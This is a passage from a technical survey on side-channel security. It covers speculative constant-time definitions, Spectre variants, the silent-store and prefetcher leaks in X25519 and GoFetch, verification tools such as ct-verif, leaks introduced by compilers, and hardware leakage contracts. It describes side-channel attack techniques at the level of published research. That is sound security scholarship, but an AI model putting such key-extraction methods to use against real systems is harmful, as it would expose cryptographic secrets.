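6. The attacker measures which part of B is now fast to read, and learns at least some bits of the secret from its position.

This program is constant-time under the address-trace model. With the input 20, it makes one comparison and stops, whatever lies beyond the end of A.

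Arranz-Olmos and colleagues extend the model by treating the predictions as a second input that the attacker controls. Let d be a list of predictions, one for each branch, and let L\*(σ, d) be the trace of a run that starts in σ and follows d instead of the actual conditions. In this trace, each branch contributes the true value of its condition and each memory access contributes its address. A program is speculative constant-time if, for every d,

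$$\sigma \equiv_{\text{pub}} \sigma' \;\Longrightarrow\; L^*(\sigma, d) = L^*(\sigma', d)$$

For the program above, we take the list that predicts "true" at the only branch. The trace then contains the address of B[A[20]], which changes with the secret, so the program fails.

Real attackers do not control every branch this precisely, so the definition is pessimistic. But it does not require a description of how a particular branch predictor works, and vendors do not publish enough detail to write one.

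This kind of attack can work without an out-of-bounds array index. Another program by Arranz-Olmos and colleagues writes a secret into a ten-entry array, then uses a loop to overwrite every entry with a public value. It then reads the entry that held the secret and uses the value as an address. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop will exit before its first iteration, the read returns the old secret.

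One remedy is to put a fence after every branch, an instruction that prevents the processor from continuing on a guess, but this makes the program much slower. Using a flag slows the program less. After the loop, the program sets the flag if the counter is not 10, and replaces the value it has read with 0 if the flag is set. It does this with arithmetic, which branch prediction does not affect, so the address is 0 on a mispredicted path.

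Branches are not the only thing that processors predict. The following program has none:

```
mem[a] := secret
mem[a] := public
v := mem[a]
mem[v] := 0
```

To save time, a processor may guess that the read in the third line does not depend on the write just before it. The read then returns the secret, and the last line uses it as an address. This is Spectre-v4. The definition above accepts the program because d contains only predictions about branches. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues therefore add a prediction for each read that specifies which of the values previously stored at that address it returns. Speculative constant-time assumes a list of guesses a processor might make, and a proof covers only those guesses.

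Speculative noninterference is a different property, which Marco Guarnieri and colleagues introduced in 2020 together with a tool called Spectector. It requires only that speculation reveal nothing new. In the notation used here, with L\*(σ) for the ordinary trace, a program satisfies it if, for every d,

$$\sigma \equiv_{\text{pub}} \sigma' \ \text{ and }\ L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; L^*(\sigma, d) = L^*(\sigma', d)$$

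The extra condition excludes pairs of runs that the observer could already distinguish without speculation. For example, the lookup fragment r := T[s] reveals s in an ordinary run, so it is not speculative constant-time. But it contains no branch to mispredict, so speculation reveals nothing more and the fragment satisfies speculative noninterference.

A program is speculative constant-time exactly when it is constant-time and satisfies speculative noninterference. The two properties together imply speculative constant-time because the extra condition in speculative noninterference, that the ordinary runs have the same trace, always holds in a constant-time program. For the converse, we take a speculative constant-time program and two starting states σ and σ′ that agree on public data, and let d be the predictions that are correct for σ. The two runs under d have the same trace. The trace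 includes the true condition of every branch, so d is also correct for σ′. Both runs are then ordinary runs with the same trace, so the program is constant-time.

Cryptographic code needs to be constant-time and to satisfy speculative noninterference, because an ordinary table lookup can expose a key just as speculation can. Speculative noninterference alone is useful for software not written to be constant-time, when the aim is to rule out leaks that appear only because the processor speculates.

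### Values in memory

Some optimizations depend on values that the program only stores or copies. One of them, silent-store suppression, skips a write to memory if the same value is already there. To cover it, L has to reveal one more bit at every write, where a is the address, w is the new value and mem(a) is the old one:

$$L_{\text{silent}}(\sigma) = (L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma),\ [\,w = \text{mem}(a)\,])$$

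The bit in square brackets is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise.

This small change is enough to break a standard piece of constant-time code. X25519, a widely used key-exchange algorithm, has to swap two numbers f and g or leave them alone, depending on a secret bit b. An if statement would leak b, so the program does the same arithmetic in both cases:

```
mask := -b
x := (f xor g) and mask
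f := f xor x
g := g xor x
```

The mask is all ones if b is 1 and all zeros if b is 0. Suppose f is 6 and g is 3, or 110 and 011 in binary, so f xor g is 101. If b is 1, x is 101, and the last two lines turn f into 3 and g into 6. If b is 0, x is 0, and the program writes 6 and 3 back where they were. The instructions and addresses are the same either way, but in the second case both writes are silent. The program performs this swap for each bit of the key, so an observer who can detect silent writes learns the key.

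Barthe, Böhme and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Side-channel Security of Cryptographic Implementations against Future Microarchitectures*, found this leak in the libsodium library during a large study of optimizations that chip designers might adopt. They wrote 18 descriptions of what hardware reveals, including the ordinary address-trace model as a baseline, and six of what it speculates on, including no speculation. Combining them gave 108 leakage models. Besides silent stores, the models covered optimizations such as compressed caches, registers that share storage when they hold the same value, and shortcuts for easy arithmetic.

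The tests covered 25 implementations of eight cryptographic algorithms from five libraries. The target for each implementation and model was 100 pairs of inputs that differed only in their secrets, but some of the slower combinations reached a time limit first. Both inputs of a pair ran in an emulator, and their traces were compared. A difference proves that the program leaks under that model, but a program that shows none may still leak on untested inputs.

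Every implementation leaked under some of the models, though all but two followed the constant-time rules. The two exceptions were versions of AES with table lookups. One library, libjade, came with a formal proof that it followed the rules. Writing the code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, made little difference. Some leaks appeared only when the model also included speculation.

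The X25519 swap also leaked in other ways. When b is 0, x is 0, so hardware with a shortcut for "xor with zero" uses it, and hardware that stores all zero registers in one place stores x there too. An observer could recover the key through either effect. Each leak came from the masking that programmers had introduced to avoid a secret branch.

Barthe and colleagues note that these are results about models. As far as they knew, modern processors did not implement the optimizations used in their X25519 attacks. The observer in the models also sees every event clearly, while a real attacker would have to infer events from noisy measurements. The silent-store model reveals the address and value of the write, which is more than an attacker would normally see, but Barthe and colleagues found that the X25519 leak remains even if the model reveals only which instruction was silent.

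A real system, AMD's SEV-SNP, has almost the same leak. It encrypts the memory of virtual machines so that the operator of the physical machine can't read it, but the encrypted form depends only on the value and its address. Someone who watches the encrypted memory can therefore see whether a write changed the stored value, which is the bit that L_silent adds.

Prefetchers have gone from a theoretical concern to working attacks. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program asks for it. Most prefetchers look only at the addresses of earlier reads, but a data-memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the contents of memory. If it finds a value that looks like an address, it fetches whatever is stored there. An attack called Augury demonstrated this behaviour on Apple's M1 processor. To account for it, we let p(σ) be the list of addresses that the prefetcher loads at a given step:

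$$L_{\text{prefetch}}(\sigma) = (L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma),\ p(\sigma))$$

A secret can then appear in the trace as an address even if the program never uses it as one. GoFetch, which Boru Chen and colleagues published in 2024, used this to extract keys from constant-time cryptographic code on Apple processors. The attacker chooses inputs that make an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key is correct, and checks whether the prefetcher activated.

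### Where to stop

If we keep adding to L in this way, it eventually reveals every value, and no program can compute with a secret without leaking it. So a programmer who wants a proof has to leave something out of L.

The usual models assume that the operations programs can't do without don't leak. A programmer can avoid secret branches, secret addresses and division, and still compute everything with additions, shifts and bitwise operations, though the program is sometimes considerably slower. The F\* library that caught the Kyber division accordingly allows these operations on secrets but not division. Silent stores and arithmetic shortcuts are much harder to deal with because they affect the operations that remain. Barthe and colleagues cite work by Flanders and colleagues, who automatically rewrite programs to protect them against both, but the rewritten programs are significantly slower.

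Since 2019, according to Brumley, OpenSSL's security policy has not treated timing attacks from the same physical computer as vulnerabilities that call for a security bulletin. This excludes most cache attacks on OpenSSL, including CacheBleed, for which the project had earlier issued a bulletin. OpenSSL still considers such leaks important, but each bulletin takes work, and users with certified versions cannot easily change their software.

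BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, has a stricter policy, but branches and addresses may still depend on secrets for inputs of variable length. Brumley found in 2026 that both libraries leak information when they load a private key for elliptic-curve cryptography, because they accept keys of non-standard length. The signal from a single observation was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL.

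The other possibility is to restrict the hardware. If a chip maker promises that only certain instructions have variable timing, programmers can leave everything else out of L without guessing. Reineke wants leakage models to be specifications of this kind, so that a designer who adds an optimization has to check whether it reveals more than the model allows. Barthe and colleagues similarly suggest that chip makers test a proposed optimization against existing cryptographic code before building it. Their method does not obviously extend to power consumption, or to attacks such as Hertzbleed that measure power indirectly through the processor's clock speed.

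## Proving a program against a leakage model and preserving the proof through compilation

A proof of noninterference has to cover every pair of runs with the same public inputs, which is too many to test. Most methods therefore make the leakage trace part of the program, then turn the statement about two runs into one about a single run, which ordinary verification tools can check. These tools usually examine source code or an intermediate form of it, but the attacker observes the machine code as it runs, so compilation also has to preserve noninterference.

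### Writing the trace into the program

The semantics of a programming language is a set of rules for how each statement changes the state. An instrumented semantics adds to each rule what the observer sees. In their 2018 work on secure compilation, Barthe and colleagues write

$$a \xrightarrow{\;t\;} a'$$

when the program goes from state a to state a′ in one step and leaks the list t. Joining the lists from all the steps gives the leakage trace. Reading a variable leaks nothing under most of their models, an array access leaks its position, and an if statement leaks whether its condition was true. These amounts are parameters. Replacing the leak of an array access with an empty list produces the program-counter model, and the rest of the semantics stays the same.

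A model in this form is a short piece of code. HypreSpectre's *Leakage models*, part of a development in the proof assistant Coq, defines three of them as functions that take a state and return an observation or nothing. The code specifies details that an English description could leave out. In all three models, for example, a write reveals its address, but it reveals the value written only if the address is public.

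The trace can also be an ordinary program variable. Here is the branch fragment from the first section with a list called obs, which starts out empty:

```
obs := obs + [s = 1]
if s = 1 then r := (r * x) mod n
```

If we label obs as public, constant-time becomes textbook noninterference, which compares only final public values. The type checker accepted the original fragment but rejects the version with obs, because a value computed from s now reaches a public variable.

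### Two runs in one program

Many verification tools can only check properties of a single run, such as whether an assertion ever fails. Self-composition expresses noninterference as such a property. We copy the program, rename every variable in the copy (s becomes s′), and run the original followed by the copy. We assume at the start that the public inputs are equal, and assert at the end that obs = obs′. The assertion holds for all inputs exactly when the program is noninterferent.

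This works in theory, but the proof is difficult because the prover has to fully describe the original's behavior before comparing the copy with it. Self-composition can also square the number of paths. A program with ten if statements in a row can have 1,024 paths, and its self-composition can have more than a million.

A product program runs the two copies side by side instead. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016) found in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* that this is especially simple for the constant-time property. All the models they consider reveal branch conditions, so two runs that take different branches have already violated the property. The product program can therefore assert that the two conditions are equal and then send both copies down the same branch, so it has no more paths than the original program.

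One of their examples copies m bytes out of a longer array, starting at a secret position. In simplified form, it is

```
j := 0
for i := 0 to n - 1
    if start <= i and i < start + m then
        out[j] := in[i]
        j := j + 1
```

The lengths n and m are public. The loop always runs n times, so the total time may look roughly constant. The product program has two copies of every variable except those that are obviously equal in both runs, which are n, m and the loop counter i:

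```
j := 0;  j' := 0
for i := 0 to n - 1
    assert (start <= i and i < start + m)
         = (start' <= i and i < start' + m)
    if start <= i and i < start + m then
        assert j = j'
        out[j] := in[i];  out'[j'] := in'[i]
        j := j + 1;  j' := j' + 1
```

The first assertion requires the prover to show that the two conditions are either both true or both false for all values of start, start′ and i that can occur. The proof fails because there is a counterexample. If m is 2, start is 1 and start′ is 2, then at i = 1 the first condition is true and the second is false.

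To remove the branch, we can use a mask that is all ones if i is in the range and zero otherwise, and compute it with arithmetic. The loop body becomes

```
out[j] := out[j] or (in[i] and mask)
j := j + (mask mod 2)
```

The out array starts with zeros. This version passes under the program-counter model, but under the address-trace model the product program still has to assert j = j′ before the write. With the same numbers as before, the assertion fails at i = 2, because the first copy has already found a byte to keep, so j is 1 while j′ is still 0. The address of the write reveals where the range begins.

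The version that passes loops over every output position j for each i, and uses the mask to keep in[i] only if i equals start + j. Both positions are now loop counters that do not depend on start, so the assertions are easy to prove. This takes n × m rounds instead of n, so copying 16 bytes out of 64 takes 1,024 rounds.

### ct-verif

Almeida and colleagues built a tool called ct-verif on this construction. Their theory takes the leakage model as a parameter. A program that never crashes is constant-time under the chosen model if and only if no assertion in its product program can fail. They proved this in Coq for a small language. The tool itself uses the address-trace model.

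The programmer marks the public inputs of a C function. The compiler Clang translates the function into LLVM, an intermediate language, and optimizes it. After a further translation, ct-verif builds the product program and passes its assertions to an automatic solver. Loops often make proofs hard to automate because someone has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before every iteration. Here the invariant is usually a list of variables that have the same value in both copies of the program, which ct-verif can find itself.

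On a 2.7 GHz Intel i7, the tool took about three seconds to verify the small cipher TEA and half a minute to verify the OpenSSL code that decrypts messages in TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. A version of the same procedure built from NaCl took two minutes. The slowest example reported, a Curve25519 implementation, took just under eight minutes. Almeida and colleagues had to write the loop invariant by hand for one function in a fixed-point arithmetic library.

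Some real code branches on a secret for good reason. A NaCl function checks whether a message is authentic before decrypting it, and returns at once if it is not. The result of the check depends on the secret key, so the branch violates constant-time. But the function returns the result to its caller, and the protocol usually announces it anyway. Almeida and colleagues therefore let the programmer declare public outputs as well as public inputs. The definition then compares only pairs of runs that agree on both:

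$$\sigma \equiv_{\text{pub}} \sigma' \ \text{ and }\ \text{out}_{\text{pub}}(\sigma) = \text{out}_{\text{pub}}(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma')$$

ct-verif checks this by letting the two copies diverge at the branches the programmer has marked, recording what each copy leaks, and comparing the records at the end.

This made it possible to verify an OpenSSL function that checks the padding of an RSA message and has to branch on the result because of how other code calls it. With the returned message length declared public, the proof took less than a second and showed that the function leaks nothing beyond that length. The proof relies on the programmer's judgment that an attacker can safely learn the length, which depends on the caller.

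The OpenSSL result for TLS has a larger gap because OpenSSL implements AES and SHA-1 in assembly language, which ct-verif does not analyze. The proof therefore shows that any leak must come from those two routines, and Almeida and colleagues note that the AES routine accesses memory at secret-dependent addresses. The tool also assumes that the memory allocator's choice of addresses does not depend on secret data. It could not handle the complete SHA-256 function in NaCl without extra annotations, because that function keeps secret and public values in the same block of memory and the analysis did not distinguish them.

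The tool's model also leaves out timing that depends on an instruction's operands. The masked version of the copying loop contains a remainder operation, which some compilers and processors may carry out as a slow division, and ct-verif would not report it.

Finally, the proof covers LLVM code. Almeida and colleagues argue that translation to machine code generally preserves branches and that most of the memory accesses it adds are to fixed stack locations. They make no similar claim about operands, because the compiler may choose a machine instruction whose timing differs from what the model assumes.

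### Predictions as an ordinary input

Speculative constant-time, as defined in the previous section, requires equal traces for every list of predictions d. Verifying it seemed to require new tools that simulate a processor running ahead on a guess. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues showed that a simple rewriting step is enough. Their transformation, speculation-passing style, makes d an ordinary input and lets the program follow it. The bounds check from the previous section becomes

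```
leak (input < size(A))
if first(d) then
    remove the first entry of d
    y := A[input]
    z := B[y]
```

The line that starts with "leak" adds the condition's actual value to the trace, and the if statement then ignores that value and follows the prediction. An ordinary run of the new program therefore behaves like a speculative run of the old one. In the new program's product program, the assertion y = y′ before the read of B[y] can fail when the input is 20 and the prediction is "true".

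Arranz-Olmos and colleagues proved that a program is speculative constant-time if and only if its rewritten version is constant-time. The rewritten program's trace is the original's with each prediction inserted after the corresponding condition. Both runs in a comparison use the same predictions, so inserting them cannot change whether the two traces are equal. The rewritten program is longer by only a constant factor, and the same approach works for Spectre-v4 and for finer leakage models.

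They tested it with three existing tools on 16 small programs that Paul Kocher wrote to evaluate Spectre protections in Microsoft's compiler. Each came in its original vulnerable form and two repaired forms, making 48 programs in all. Three of the repaired programs were still insecure, so 19 of the 48 were insecure.

Binsec/Rel, which explores a program's paths symbolically, found the 16 original vulnerabilities but missed the other three, because finding them would have meant following loops far beyond the experiment's limit of 200. Binsec/Haunted, a tool designed for speculation, gave the same results. It took 111 seconds in total, while Binsec/Rel took 43 on the rewritten programs. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues attribute the difference to improvements in Binsec/Rel since Binsec/Haunted came out, so the comparison does not show that rewriting is inherently faster. The third tool, ctgrind,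 runs a program on concrete inputs and tracks where secret data goes. It missed the same three programs with random predictions but caught them when every prediction was set to "true".

For the secure programs, they wrote proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant, which took about ten lines each on average. They also used EasyCrypt for a routine from TLS that is secure only under the cache-line model. It reads from a block of memory that begins at a multiple of 64, at a secret offset r that is always below 64. If the block begins at 64k, the observer sees

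$$\left\lfloor \frac{64k + r}{64} \right\rfloor = k$$

whatever r is. The program keeps r below 64 with arithmetic and not with a branch, so the equation also holds after a wrong prediction. No earlier tool could verify speculative constant-time for a model that requires this kind of calculation. In all these experiments, though, the researchers rewrote the programs by hand.

### When the same inputs give different traces

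Comparing two traces makes sense only if a program always produces the same trace for the same inputs, but real programming languages leave some decisions open. For example, a function might create a two-entry array on the stack and swap the entries. The language does not specify where the array goes, so two runs with identical inputs may access different addresses. The function fails the equal-traces definition even though it handles no secrets.

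Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, begin by restating the property for one run at a time. A deterministic program is constant-time if there is a function f that calculates the trace from public data alone:

$$\exists f\ \ \forall \sigma:\quad L^*(\sigma) = f(\text{pub}(\sigma))$$

The same f has to work for all secrets. If we could pick a different f for each secret, we could build that secret into f, and every program would pass.

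For the array, f also needs to know the address, but it would be too generous to let the compiler choose the address in any way it likes. A compiler could then put the array in one of two places depending on a bit of the key, and every access to the array would reveal that bit. Conoly and colleagues require that the choice depend only on what the observer has already seen. They represent the choice as an unknown function A, called an oracle, that takes the trace so far and returns the next address. With L\*_A(σ) for the trace of a run that uses A, the definition becomes

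$$\exists f\ \ \forall A\ \ \forall \sigma:\quad L^*_A(\sigma) = f(A, \text{pub}(\sigma))$$

The swap function passes, because f can ask A for the address of the array and then list the four accesses.

Details of this kind are easy to get wrong. In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues did not record the oracle's answers in the trace. When a program allocated two arrays in a row, the oracle received the same trace both times, so it had to return the same address. They noticed this accidental guarantee and added the answers to the trace.

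Inputs that arrive during a run need different treatment. One example is a login program that reads a public username, looks up the password, reads the user's attempt and prints whether the two match. The program branches on whether the attempt is correct, so the trace depends on that bit as well as the username. Conoly and colleagues prove that it depends only on these two things, assuming that the helper functions are constant-time. The theorem therefore specifies how much the program reveals about the password, much as ct-verif's public outputs do.

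Their method covers only programs that terminate. To cover a server that runs indefinitely, the method would have to be extended or supplemented with a separate argument about each round of the server's main loop.

### Leaks that compilers add

Compilers have to preserve a program's results, but nothing in the definition of C requires them to preserve its leakage trace. The following code sets x to y if the secret bit b is 1, and leaves x alone if b is 0:

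```
mask := -b
x := (y and mask) or (x and not mask)
```

It has no branch. Barthe and colleagues report that Clang 5.0, with a common optimization level and an older 32-bit Intel processor as the target, compiled it to the equivalent of

```
if b then x := y
```

The two programs compute the same thing, so the compilation is correct by the usual standard, even though the programmer wrote the first version only to avoid the second.

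Researchers have attacked leaks of this kind. Thierry Kaufmann and colleagues attacked an implementation of Curve25519 built with Microsoft's MSVC 2015 compiler. Barthe and colleagues explain that the source code was constant-time on the assumption that a 64-bit multiplication does not leak its operands, but the compiled multiplications ran faster on small values. In 2024 Antoon Purnal reported that Clang had made the same change to ML-KEM's reference code as to the example above. The source code used a mask to convert each secret message bit into a number, but the compiled program branched on the bit.

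In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) investigated how common the problem is. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at seven optimization levels and for six processor architectures. This gave 6,608 binaries, each containing several algorithms, for a total of 44,604 test cases. They ran each case eight times in an emulator and looked for branches and memory addresses that changed with the key.

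They found leaks introduced by compilation on every architecture they tested, with both compilers and at every optimization level, including the recommended defaults. Some were in code that researchers had formally verified at the source level. They notified the developers of five libraries about compiler leaks or mistakes in the source, including the developers of HACL\*, which is known for its proofs. The compilers had usually recognized an arithmetic pattern and replaced it with a branch or a memory access. The most popular architectures, x86-64 and 64-bit ARM, had fewer problems, perhaps because developers pay more attention to them.

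These numbers may miss some leaks, because eight runs can fail to reveal a rare one and the tests did not cover operand timing. They may also overstate the danger, because Schneider and colleagues did not check which leaks an attacker could use, and some may be harmless. Whether a leak is harmless makes little difference to a source-level proof, because the property proved is that there are no such leaks at all.

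A developer can respond by writing assembly, checking each compiled binary, or using a compiler that preserves the property. Assembly must be rewritten for each architecture, and a check is valid only for one compiler version and one set of options. Compilers that preserve the property are rarely used. According to Schneider and colleagues, they support few processors and often require expert annotations, and Linux distributions build their cryptographic libraries with GCC and LLVM instead.

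### Constant-time simulation

To prove an ordinary compiler correct, we define a relation ≈ between states of the source and compiled programs, such as "all variables have the same values". We then show that whenever a ≈ α and the source program steps from a to b, the compiled program steps from α to some β with b ≈ β. This proof technique, called simulation, guarantees correct results but does not constrain leakage.

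Useful compilers can't meet the simplest additional requirement, which is that the source and compiled programs leak the same thing at each step. When there aren't enough registers, for example, the compiler has to move some variables to the stack (spilling), so the compiled program accesses memory where the source program did not.

Constant-time simulation, which Barthe and colleagues introduced, allows the trace to change but requires it to change in the same way in every run. It considers two source steps and the two matching compiled steps at once:

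$$a \xrightarrow{t} b, \quad a' \xrightarrow{t} b', \quad \alpha \xrightarrow{\tau} \beta, \quad \alpha' \xrightarrow{\tau'} \beta'$$

Here a ≈ α and b ≈ β, and likewise for the primed states. We assume that the two runs are at the same point in the code and that the two source steps leak the same t. The compiler designer must then prove that τ = τ′ and the runs are again at the same point afterwards. If this holds for every step and the source program is constant-time, it follows by induction on the steps that the compiled program is constant-time too.

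Spilling meets the requirement because the memory accesses it adds are at fixed distances from the top of the stack, so they are the same in both runs. Constant folding, an optimization that replaces an expression like 0 × T[i] with 0, also meets it because it removes the access to T[i] from both traces.

Clang's treatment of the mask does not meet this condition. Suppose b is 1 in one run and 0 in the other. The source steps are pure arithmetic and leak nothing, so the assumption about t holds. The compiled branch leaks "true" in the first run and "false" in the second, so τ and τ′ differ. The optimization still passes the ordinary simulation test because x always ends up with the right value.

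One source step often compiles to several steps. The designer then also has to predict how many and prove that the number is the same in both runs. Otherwise one run could get ahead of the other, and the proof would compare steps that don't correspond.

This proof is separate from the proof of ordinary correctness, so researchers can add it to an already verified compiler. Barthe and colleagues did this in Coq for a set of typical optimizations in a small language. Their theorem assumes that the source program is deterministic and never performs an invalid operation. It also assumes that if two runs have equal traces, their leakage is equal at every step. This can fail if some steps leak nothing, because the same observation may then come from different steps in the two runs. They therefore add a neutral marker to the trace for each step that leaks nothing.

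### Compilers with a preservation proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. According to Conoly and colleagues, an earlier project extended that proof to cover constant-time preservation for 17 of the compiler's 20 passes, the successive transformations it applies to a program. The project avoided the problem of unspecified addresses because CompCert already models memory deterministically.

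*FreeSBee* (2026) also uses CompCert, but to remove variation in execution time, including variation already in the source. It analyses which parts of a program handle secrets and adds a compiler pass that rewrites those parts. The evidence that this works comes from timing measurements and an analysis of the compiled binary for a test program that uses AES. This is weaker evidence than a preservation theorem, but the method can be applied to code that was not constant-time to begin with.

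Jasmin is a language for fast cryptographic code that gives the programmer almost as much control as assembly. In 2021 Barthe, Grégoire, Laporte and Swarn Priya proved that its compiler preserves constant-time under the address-trace model. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues extended this result to finer models, such as the cache-line and operand-size models described in the previous section. Such an extension needs its own proof, because preservation under one model does not imply preservation under another. A compiler can keep every branch and address free of secrets and still emit a multiplication whose time depends on its operands, as in the Curve25519 leak.

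Proofs about speculation are less advanced. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-time by Compilation* (2025), Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues gave examples, for both GCC and Jasmin, of programs that are speculative constant-time before compilation but not afterwards. Spilling, for example, is harmless in ordinary runs but can move a secret from a register, which no memory access can reach, to the stack, where a speculative read past the end of an array might reach it. They proved preservation for a smaller compiler modelled on important parts of Jasmin, not for Jasmin as a whole.

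For programs with unspecified addresses, Conoly and colleagues had to decide what a compiler should preserve. The source program and the compiled program receive the same inputs and print the same outputs, so a theorem can refer to those in both. Stack allocations have no such counterpart, since the compiler may combine or remove them. Conoly and colleagues formulated two possible requirements:

- Under the stricter one, the source program's address choices must follow from those of the compiled program, and the compiled trace must follow from the source trace and the compiled program's choices.
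- Under the looser one, only the way the trace depends on address choices has to carry over.

The looser requirement gives the compiler more freedom to reorder code. Suppose a program picks an unspecified value x, reads a memory location and then prints x. If the compiler moves the read to the front, x may depend on the address of that read. The looser requirement permits this, but the stricter one forbids it because the source program picks x before the read. However, the looser requirement protects only the trace, so it does not prevent a printed address from depending on a secret.

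Conoly and colleagues proved both for the existing compiler of Bedrock2, a C-like language, without changing the compiler. They combined this with proofs about individual programs to get theorems about RISC-V machine code that don't require trust in the compiler or the definition of the source language. The theorems still require trust in the description of the machine code, including its leakage model. That model treats instruction addresses, data addresses and the outcome of each branch as leaked, and assumes that an addition leaks nothing. Conoly and colleagues left to future work the question of whether a real processor behaves this way.

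## Proving that a processor leaks no more than the model says

Conoly and colleagues left open whether a real processor reveals only what their leakage model lists. Researchers who have a processor's design can settle this for that processor by proving a theorem. The design is code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and it specifies how every register changes from one clock cycle to the next.

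The theorem needs a precise statement of what the processor may reveal. A leakage contract provides this statement as an ISA-level leakage model shared by programmers and hardware designers. Programmers prove that their programs are noninterferent under the contract, and designers prove that their processor reveals nothing to an attacker beyond what the contract allows. Guarnieri and colleagues introduced such contracts in 2021.

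### Contracts built from atoms

Reineke assembles a contract from small pieces called atoms. An atom consists of a condition π, which determines whether the atom applies to the instruction about to run, and a function φ, which gives what the observer then learns. A set S of atoms defines the leakage model

$$L_S(\sigma) = \{\,\varphi(\sigma) \mid (\pi, \varphi) \in S \text{ and } \pi(\sigma) \text{ is true}\,\}$$

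His example processor has only two instructions. The first, li, loads a fixed number into a register, and the second, div, divides one register by another. Four atoms are useful here:

| Atom | Applies to | Reveals |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | li | the number being loaded |
| dividend | div | the value of the first operand |
| divisor | div | the value of the second operand |
| fast path | div | whether the second operand is 0 or 1 |

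Each observation carries a label, so that nobody can confuse a dividend of 7 with a divisor of 7. Consider this program:

```
li  R1, 6
li  R2, 7
div R3, R1, R2
```

Under the contract {divisor}, the first two steps reveal nothing and the third reveals "divisor = 7". If we add the immediate and dividend atoms, the first two steps reveal 6 and 7, and the third reveals both operands.

### The attacker and contract satisfaction

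A contract describes one instruction at a time, but the attacker watches the microarchitecture, which advances one clock cycle at a time. We write the microarchitecture's state as (σ, μ), where σ is the part the ISA specifies and μ is the rest, such as the contents of caches and predictors. Reineke models the attacker as a function Atk that maps each state to what the attacker sees. A run from (σ, μ) then produces an attacker trace, Atk\*(σ, μ), with one observation per cycle.

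The choice of Atk matters as much as the choice of L. One attacker may see only the total running time, and another may be able to probe a shared cache. A third may see the exact cycle in which each instruction retires (finishes and makes its result final). Most of the automated proofs described below assume this third attacker. Anyone who knows when every instruction retires also knows when the program ends, so these proofs also cover the attacker who sees only the total running time. They do not automatically cover one who probes the cache. If a program reads one secret address while the cache is empty, the read is slow whatever the address is, but afterwards the cache holds the line containing that address, which the attacker can identify by probing.

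A processor satisfies the contract L for the attacker Atk if, for all σ, σ′ and μ,

$$L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{Atk}^*(\sigma, \mu) = \text{Atk}^*(\sigma', \mu)$$

Whenever the attacker can tell two runs apart, the contract traces of those runs must differ too. The definition does not mention secrets, because a hardware designer cannot know which data a program will treat as secret.

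### The divider

We return to Reineke's divider, which takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. Loading a number always takes one cycle. We assume the attacker sees when instructions retire.

The processor satisfies the contract {divisor}. If two runs have the same contract trace, they divide at the same steps and by the same divisors, so each step takes the same number of cycles in both. The contract reveals more than this attacker can see, since divisors of 7 and 42 give different contract traces but the same timing.

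The processor also satisfies the tighter contract {fast path}, because that one bit determines how long a division takes. The tighter contract lets programmers prove more programs secure. For example, the division fragment r := x / s, with a secret s that is always at least 2, fails under {divisor} because the trace contains s, but passes under {fast path} because the trace contains the same "no" for every s.

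The processor violates the contract {immediate, dividend}. To prove this, we need two starting states that have the same contract trace but different timing. Reineke uses a program that divides R1 by R2:

| Starting state | R1 | R2 | Contract trace | Duration of the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0 | 0 | dividend = 0 | 1 cycle |
| σ′ | 0 | 42 | dividend = 0 | 32 cycles |

A programmer who relied on this contract could prove the division fragment secure for a public x and any secret s. The attacker would still learn whether s is 0 or 1.

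### Combining the two proofs

Suppose that a program is noninterferent under L and that a processor satisfies L for the attacker Atk. Let σ and σ′ be two starting states of this program with the same public data. Then

$$\sigma \equiv_{\text{pub}} \sigma' \;\Longrightarrow\; L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{Atk}^*(\sigma, \mu) = \text{Atk}^*(\sigma', \mu)$$

The theorem about the program and the theorem about the processor together show that the program is noninterferent for the real attacker on the real design. A library proved secure under a contract is therefore secure on every processor that satisfies the contract, including future ones.

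Both runs have to start with the same μ. Reineke's definition of noninterference on hardware omits this condition, but the proof needs it, and *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (Correnson, Zeng and Hofmann, 2026) includes it. Without it, two runs of a program that handles no secrets could differ in timing because their caches started with different contents. The attacker may know the initial cache contents, but the condition assumes that no secret has influenced them. If an earlier program left traces of a key in the cache, the theorem does not cover them.

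A processor that satisfies one contract also satisfies every more revealing one. Suppose the processor satisfies L₂, and L₁ is at least as revealing as L₂. Two runs with the same L₁ trace also have the same L₂ trace, and so the same attacker trace. For example, if the divider satisfies {fast path}, it also satisfies {divisor}.

For programs, the implication goes the other way, so a contract that reveals more is easier for a processor to satisfy but excludes more programs. (Reineke calls the less revealing contract the stronger one because he compares the guarantees of the hardware.) Every processor in this framework satisfies a contract that reveals the complete architectural state, because two runs with equal contract traces must then start in the same state. If the contract reveals nothing, a processor satisfies it only if the attacker sees the same thing whatever the program does.

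### Separating security from correctness

The contract trace comes from an idealized machine that follows the ISA, while the attacker observes the actual processor. A direct proof of contract satisfaction therefore has to relate four runs at once, two on each machine. It also has to show that the processor computes what the ISA specifies, which is itself a hard verification problem.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, separated the two tasks. They start from a signal in the processor that shows when an instruction retires. Let R(σ, μ) be the list of architectural states at those moments. The processor implements the ISA correctly if

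$$R(\sigma, \mu) = \sigma_0,\ \sigma_1,\ \sigma_2,\ \dots$$

and the architectural state never changes in between. We can then compute the contract's observations from the processor's own registers, by applying L to each state in the list, and require for all σ, σ′ and μ that

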